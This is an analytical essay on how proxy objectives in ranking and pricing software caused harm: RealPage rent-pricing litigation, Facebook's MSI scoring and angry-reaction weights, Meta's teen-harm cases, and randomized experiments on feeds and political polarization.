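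American landlords had used this kind of software since the 2000s. Public scrutiny began in October 2022, when the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage's influence on rents. Within months, renters had filed many lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several large landlords to the case. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would restrict the software's use of competitors' recent private data.

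On 21 July 2026, the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements of $359.9 million in the private lawsuits. A federal court had approved them by mid-October. Millions of renters may qualify for a payment, according to Scripps News' *Overpay on rent?* (2026). The companies that settled agreed to change their practices but deny any wrongdoing. The court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Some landlords have made separate agreements with governments. LivCor, which owns apartments for the investment firm Blackstone, reached a $7 million deal with nine states, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

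### Did the software raise rents?

RealPage argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that it sometimes recommended lower rents, and that a shortage of housing explained the increases. Landlords' freedom to reject recommendations is only a partial defence, because recommendations they follow half the time can still raise average rents. The housing shortage is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because rents rise for many reasons and nobody can observe what the same landlords would have charged without the software.

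The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim used data from 2005 to 2019 to compare buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times, which supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to demand. But rents were also higher where more landlords used it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger increase of $70 a month in apartments that used the software, or $3.8 billion in 2023.

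Both estimates rely on a model of what competitive rents would have been, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the method. If the White House figure is roughly right, the settlements come to less than a tenth of one year's cost. They also cover only people who rented after 18 October 2018, probably because American law generally gives private plaintiffs four years to bring an antitrust claim. Because the problem was discovered slowly, renters who may have overpaid before then get nothing for those years.

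Journalists brought the problem to public attention more than a decade after landlords began using RealPage's pricing software. People in the industry had seen rents rising but had less reason to object, because the company was selling higher revenue and landlords were paying for it. ProPublica reported that a RealPage executive said at an industry event in 2021 that he thought the software was driving the increases.

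### The new laws

In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates information from competing owners. A California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to every industry. It forbids companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restricts competition, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices.

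These laws are well suited to arrangements like the one alleged against RealPage, where investigators can look for shared data and a common adviser. They probably would not cover two petrol stations that bought separate learning programs and never agreed on anything. Judges and regulators would first have to decide whether high prices without an agreement should be illegal, and how to distinguish them from prices that are high for ordinary reasons.

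Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest looking for programs that retaliate when a competitor cuts its price. Given the 2026 results, a better test would also include price rises and unfamiliar competitors, and would measure how high prices go, regardless of how the program responds to a price cut. But someone has to suspect a problem before demanding the program. In Germany, economists raised that suspicion using public price records, which few markets have.

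## Facebook's changes to what its feed rewards

LeCun argued in 2019 that companies change a bad objective once problems surface, and gave the example of Facebook's news feed, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped maximizing time spent. Two years later Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave regulators and journalists a large collection of internal documents that can be used to check this example. The feed is a supervised ranking system like X's, so engineers can change what it rewards by changing the weights in its formula, and when a change takes years, the reason is usually not technical.

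### From clicks to "meaningful social interactions"

A feed that rewards clicks favours headlines that promise more than the article delivers. In August 2014 Facebook announced that it would also consider how long people stayed on an article after clicking, because someone who comes straight back was probably disappointed. In June 2015 it said it would count how long people looked at a post in the feed itself. Misleading headlines were less effective at increasing time spent than at getting clicks, but rewarding time spent favoured video, which people can watch for a long time without talking to anyone.

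In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would instead promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second reason, based on the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, adding that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

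The company measured its success with a point system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. By August 2018, tests showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

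As LeCun said, Facebook had accepted a loss on its old measure in order to change its objective. But the new score was still a count of activity, and only its multipliers could distinguish a conversation between cousins from an argument between strangers.

### How the weights reordered posts

In 2016 Facebook introduced five emoji reactions besides the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used the leaked documents to trace how much weight the feed's ranking gave them. From 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes, because it took slightly more effort than a like and seemed to express a stronger feeling. Facebook later lowered the weight of the angry reaction in three stages.

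To see what this did, suppose 1,000 people see a post about a school fundraiser and 1,000 see a post accusing a politician of treason. Each post gets two long comments. The fundraiser also gets 100 likes, while the accusation gets 40 likes and 30 angry reactions. If a like always counts as 1 and a long comment as 30, the fundraiser scores 100 + 60 = 160. The accusation scores 40 + 60 = 100, plus 30 times the weight of an angry reaction.

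| Period | Weight of an angry reaction | Fundraiser | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 160 | 250 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 160 | 220 |
| From 2020 | 1.5 | 160 | 145 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 160 | 100 |

The fundraiser moves ahead of the accusation when the weight of the angry reaction falls below 2. Even with that weight at zero, the formula would still reward arguments. If the accusation drew five long comments instead of two, it would score 190 and stay ahead of the fundraiser. The real formula used more than 10,000 signals, so no single weight decided the order of a whole feed.

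Some commentators thought Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post article had made too much of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions had received the extra weight, and Reason pointed out that people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". They are right that Facebook had not set out to promote anger. A 2020 document put weekly use at 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. With love and angry reactions at five points each, angry reactions would supply less than 2% of the points from the three.

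That average is a poor guide to political posts, because the feed ranks posts individually. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation and on toxic political posts. The weight given to those reactions could therefore determine which political posts people saw, even if it hardly affected posts such as holiday photographs.

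### What staff noticed

In the first warning, which was about the reactions, a staff member wrote that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In the summer of 2018, about six months after the switch to MSI, Facebook surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make "bad content or underperform". Peretti had a business interest in complaining, since the change had contributed to a fall in BuzzFeed's traffic. But a team of Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

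In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices. But a shift in what parties post also affects users of the old feed, so an ordinary A/B test would probably have missed what Facebook learned from the parties.

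Another internal report from 2019, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarized, found that the MSI change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. By then Facebook had good evidence, from surveys, publishers, political parties and its own data on reactions, that the score favoured posts the company did not want to favour. None of this evidence measured how much angrier users became. Later experiments have addressed the separate question of whether feeds change people's political attitudes.

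### What executives refused

Staff proposed two main fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested that Facebook reduce the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The team later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if models predicted that it would get more comments and shares as users passed it on. In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed this boost for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content.

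In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but did not think the company could "go broad", and the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging repairs by their effect on MSI, the score that staff had identified as part of the problem. In August 2021, 28 months after the data scientist's proposal, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

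The other repair was to cut the value of the angry reaction. In July 2019 a proposal circulated to count "angry", "wow" and "haha" no more than a like, or not at all. One employee thought this was an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments. Facebook rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the company had chosen to be cautious and to treat all emotions the same. The idea came up again later that year, along with a suggestion to remove the angry button, but Facebook again left the weights unchanged.

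This second refusal had a better justification than the one Stepanov recorded. Employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that anger people can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A company takes a position on what people ought to feel whether it marks down anger or counts an angry reaction as five likes.

In 2020 research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook then cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Facebook therefore completed all five steps for this fault, but the repair had been proposed 14 months earlier.

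LeCun and Russell argued in the middle of this period, two months after the July proposal. LeCun worked on AI research and may not have known about the proposal. Facebook had replaced one faulty objective with another in the feed he described as corrected, and other employees were already asking for a further correction.

### Facebook's account

Facebook did not dispute that the score had side effects. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told reporters people will find ways to exploit "any optimization" and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, said the company continued to look for content that causes negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, and show it less. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many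 of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Stone was answering a stronger claim than staff had made. Staff wrote that the formula rewarded outrage, which can be true even if the formula explains little of any country's politics. Backstrom's point is fairer, and his team's work supports it. Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and reporters chose what to quote, so the public record may leave out fixes that went smoothly.

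### The ranking fault of 2021 and 2022

Facebook also had a failure that nobody there wanted to keep. Its systems lower the scores of posts that are probably harmful but do not clearly break the rules, which it calls downranking. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (The Verge, 2022), citing an internal report, says the system had been distributing posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged more widely, increasing their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The system had also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

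The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They traced the surge to a bug introduced in 2019 that had no noticeable effect for about two years, much as Power Peg had sat unused on Knight's servers.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to possible risks. Meta replied that it had seen small, temporary increases on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics, and complained, according to TechHQ, that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. Both descriptions could be accurate. If flagged accounts had made up 0.1% of views, a 30% increase would raise their share to only 0.13%, even if the bug affected far more of the feed. Meta did not publish the figures that would settle whether they are.

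Nobody at Facebook defended the bug, and engineers treated it as a high-priority incident, but they still needed five months to find it. With the angry reaction, staff knew which number to change, but executives hesitated for more than a year. Outsiders learned of both problems from leaks. Sahar Massachi, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system of that size, but asked how the public would know about them.

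Downranking had failed before. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion. The usual penalty halved a score, so a harmful post with a billion points would keep 500 million and remain at the top of the feed.

### Project Mercury

MSI was supposed to improve well-being, so the natural check was to measure it. In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a related study, Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a court filing on behalf of American school districts, described in a Reuters report published by Carrier Management.

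The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher said that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies did when they knew cigarettes were harmful. Stone said that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. The filing came from lawyers suing the company, and The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* noted in November 2025 that the documents behind it were not public.

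Meta's objection has some force. People know when they have given up Facebook, so those who have read that it makes people unhappy may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. But in a longer experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues, who are independent economists, paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and also found an improvement in well-being, of about 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,940 people in each group, which Meta could easily have recruited.

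Meta could also have avoided the problem of expectations by giving randomly chosen users a different ranking, without telling users which one they had, and surveying everyone's well-being. That experiment would have been more useful for fixing the feed. Mercury compared using Facebook with not using it, so even a perfect version could not show whether the harm came from the ranking, the notifications or lost time with friends. If the method was the problem, Meta had good reason to run a better study, but the filing alleges that it never did.

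The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The alleged statement does not strictly contradict Mercury, because the published finding is about Facebook users in general, not teenage girls specifically.

### How far researchers disagree about teenagers

Researchers agree that social media exposes some teenagers to bullying and sexual exploitation and causes some to lose sleep, and that others find friends and support there. They disagree about whether it explains much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social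 media more.

The correlations are small on average. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above the average would typically be about 0.06 standard deviations lower in well-being. Critics answer that the measure mixed social media with television and games, and that an average can hide larger associations among girls who use social media heavily. Li and colleagues cite mixed results for individual adolescents, which give some support to the concern about averages.

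Official reviews have also differed in emphasis. A US National Academies report released in 2023 concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The US Surgeon General wrote the same year that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for adolescents. These statements are consistent, since the first is about proof of harm and the second is about proof of safety.

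Better experiments on individuals may not settle the dispute, because they could miss a harm that comes from a whole class using an app at once. A girl who quits the app alone may also feel worse because she misses what her friends are saying.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A court decides the narrower question of whether a company harmed a particular person. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

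An American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. The verdict does not show that the MSI score harmed her or settle the scientific dispute about harm to teenagers in general.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and set a penalty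 of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too, and a judge in the case later ordered Meta to change its products.

### The settlement with the states

The largest case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Four states accused Meta of designing features to addict children and of hiding the harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Less than ten days into the trial, before a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing and said the agreement built on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers.

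Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and product changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The $12 billion averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Paying more if its rivals accept similar limits makes commercial sense for Meta, because a company that restricts teenagers' use on its own may lose them to a competitor.

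The changes Meta agreed to make for young users include a firm cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, and less prominent like counts (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). These changes go directly against the company's interest in more use, which is probably why it took a lawsuit to get them. A commentator in Harvard's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) points out that a determined teenager could still get round them.

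The settlement hardly changes the ranking objective. Meta must offer a non-personalized feed, but only on the home screen and only to users who ask for it. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who calls this a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people that their feeds favour. A chronological feed may not be much better for users, and many dislike it.

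### Which steps failed

Facebook's staff did well at noticing the effects of the MSI score and tracing them to particular weights. They had signs of trouble within about six months and strong evidence in little more than a year. Nobody outside the company could have done the same, because users could see angry posts but not the formula, and in 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes" when they counted five times as much as likes.

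The main failure came when Facebook had to decide whether to act. Under Zuckerberg's condition for the change to reshares, evidence of harm was not enough to justify the change if it would reduce engagement. Facebook could move much faster when a failure was public. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it capped the weight on live video at 60. The weight had been as high as 600, which had helped some poor-quality videos spread very quickly.

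The repairs were incomplete because clicks, time spent and MSI measure what people do on Facebook, not whether it is good for them. Staff were able to check the change to the angry reaction by counting harmful posts before and after it. Zuckerberg's announced purpose was well-being, but a publicly known study of it found harm, and Meta stopped the study.

LeCun was right that a company can replace the objective of a ranking system, and that doing so can help. It also supports his view that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero a year before Haugen's documents became public, without a court order or a new law. But that cut came 32 months after the launch of the MSI score, and until then the feed of more than two billion people rewarded anger, by the company's own figures. This fits Russell's objection better than LeCun's description of an "unremarkable" correction. Russell's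 comparison with pollution also fits the April 2020 decision, in which the harm fell on users and public debate, while the expected loss from fixing it fell on Facebook. The record doesn't show how large the damage was, because Facebook measured the spread of bad posts much more carefully than their effect on readers.

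## Do feed algorithms polarize people?

Since 2020, researchers have studied how feeds affect people by changing their feeds at random and then asking about their politics. Most have focused on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Surveys measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the United States, the average gap grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020.

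The feeds in these experiments are mainly supervised ranking systems with no political goal, so any effect on people's politics is probably a side effect.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta and a group of academics ran the largest experiments, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The academics had the final say over the published papers, and Meta could not block any results.

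Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of posts they saw on Facebook from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. But their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

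Another experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the "echo chamber", in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. For some of their 23,377 participants, they cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. But the cut may have been too small to matter. Participants with the ordinary feed saw an average of 267 posts a day, and politics made up only about 7% of a typical American user's feed. That suggests they saw about 18 political posts a day, roughly ten of them from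 like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third would have removed only three or four.

All three experiments estimated an effect on affective polarization below 0.03 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error about as large. "No effect" therefore means that any effect was too small to detect, though these studies could detect quite small effects.

Leaving the platforms made little more difference. In a study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, the researchers had some deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election and a comparison group for only one. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* reports that the longer absence did not change political attitudes or belief in claims of electoral fraud.

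In a 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook for four weeks lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD, which some researchers cite as evidence that Facebook polarizes its users. About half of that drop came from a question about whether people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook changes what news people see, so a different answer does not show that they felt differently about the parties. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

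### What the chronological feed replaced

Facebook ran a modified algorithm during part of the 2020 experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These altered the feed that Guess and colleagues were using for comparison, and their paper did not mention the changes.

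Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused this whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have reduced such content by only 22%. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59, and without the changes it would have had 59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78. But the drop covered just over half of the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 41%.

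The criticism is mainly about how much misinformation people saw, and it weakens the finding about attitudes less. But it does mean that the feed participants left was unusually restrained. Facebook had also stopped rewarding angry reactions in the month the experiments began, so the results are weak evidence about the 2018 feed.

Algorithms still influenced participants who had the chronological feed. Their friends used the normal feed, which affected what those friends saw and shared. Iyer also reports that some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommendation algorithms.

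The project had asked Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, to evaluate it. He considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments on feeds usually require the platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give (CSMaP, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) by asking X users to install a browser extension that reordered each batch of posts before it appeared.

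The researchers used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a third of the political content and 11% of everything participants saw.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of a group of 727 people, who then saw 91% fewer of those posts. In a separate group of 529, it added hostile posts to the feeds of half the participants, who then saw 23% more.

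People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than those with the normal feed, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. Still, opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely. Most participants did not notice any effect on their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

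The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which changed only one type of content, also suggests why the chronological feed had no visible effect. Switching to that feed on Facebook changed many things at once, reducing uncivil posts but increasing political and untrustworthy ones. If these changes pushed people's feelings in opposite directions, their effects could have cancelled out.

The researchers compare the effects they measured with about three years of the long-run growth in American polarization. This gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean that a week of reranking undid three years of change. They surveyed people the day after the experiment and do not know how long the new feelings lasted. Participants reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

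*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in Science in 2025, reports no detectable difference between the parties. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to detect moderate changes in activity. Even the difference in repost rates between people who saw extra hostile posts (1.07%) and their comparison group (0.52%) was not statistically significant.

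### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and the algorithmic "For you" feed, which added posts from other accounts. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X was not involved in the study.

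The researchers switched the algorithm on for roughly half of the 1,200 or so participants who had been using the chronological feed, and off for about half of the 3,800 or so who had been using the algorithmic feed. The 2020 studies had tested only the effect of switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on made people's political views more conservative. Among those who stayed with the chronological feed, 20% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched. Among those who stayed, 33% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If views follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the group to being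 more conservative than about 55% of it.

Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. The change on the same index was only 0.02 SD and was not statistically significant. Three times as many participants tested switching off as tested switching on, so a small sample cannot explain this result.

Neither change had a measurable effect on affective polarization or on which party people supported. The shift in policy views seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the parties' supporters moved further apart on these issues without coming to like each other any less.

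The experiment matters here because it shows that a feed can change people's political opinions within weeks, not because a more conservative opinion is in itself a harm. The direction of the change may depend on the time and place. The algorithm favoured posts that got a lot of attention, and posts in its feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome describes the political shift as a possible by-product of competition for attention. On his account, a similar algorithm could favour the left in a country where left-wing posts attracted more reactions.

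### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% of posts instead of 22%) and fewer by news organizations (11% instead of 27%). People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 SD. They would still see posts from those accounts if they switched back to the chronological feed.

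The researchers checked this by collecting the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. These show what the participants would have seen if they had switched the algorithm off. They contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, or nine more in every 100 posts. People who already used the algorithm before the experiment had probably started following such accounts earlier, and they did not unfollow them when the researchers switched it off.

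This explanation is convincing but incomplete. The researchers compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not, and never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people and surveyed them again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as how much control they want over what they read. The researchers had data on followed accounts for only the 2,387 participants whose accounts they could examine. Whether the shift in opinion would fade or grow after a year is also unknown.

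### Six months of alternative rankings

The longest of these experiments tested whether a different algorithm could reduce polarization. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They kept 2,729 people on the normal rankings and gave the others one of five alternatives:

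- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people would not expect of them.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
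- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

Together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD) had the clearest effects, but the estimated effect of each of the five rankings was a reduction in polarization.

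The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. A false positive is less likely here because the five rankings agree with one another and with the result of Piccardi and colleagues. The numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Piccardi's 2.1 degrees covers only feelings toward the other party.

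Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the last survey. The characteristics that the researchers checked did not differ significantly between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

The new rankings had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A company that wanted more use would have had a reason to adopt some of these changes, at least on X, which qualifies the critics' expectation that repairs always cost money. But people reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A company that judged rankings by user satisfaction might therefore reject one that can make people less hostile.

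Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough for the effects to settle, because users usually adapt to a new ranking in about three months. That may be true of clicks, but Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adapt, and political feelings may also change slowly.

### YouTube and people who were offline

There is only weak evidence for the common fear that YouTube leads people into "filter bubbles", where its recommendations increasingly match what they already believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube with real videos. They gave some participants balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones, and found only limited effects on policy attitudes. Participants used an unfamiliar site for a short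 time, so the experiments are better evidence against rapid polarization than against slow polarization.

Another reason for doubt is that American polarization was already growing in the 1980s, long before social media. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. A feed can't directly polarize someone who never sees it, so something else, such as cable television or changes in the parties, must explain much of the rise. Affective polarization has also not risen consistently in other rich countries, although people there use many of the same platforms.

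However, the data on age and internet use end in 2012, before Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016 and Facebook began rewarding "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. The comparison is strong evidence that feeds did not start the rise in polarization, but it cannot show how much they have added since. Feeds may also indirectly affect people who are offline. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into newspapers, parliaments and other networks.

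### What experiments on individuals miss

Like holdouts, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups, such as political parties posting more attacks because a ranking rewards attacks. Researchers changed only a few thousand people's feeds, so politicians and publishers had no reason to change what they posted.

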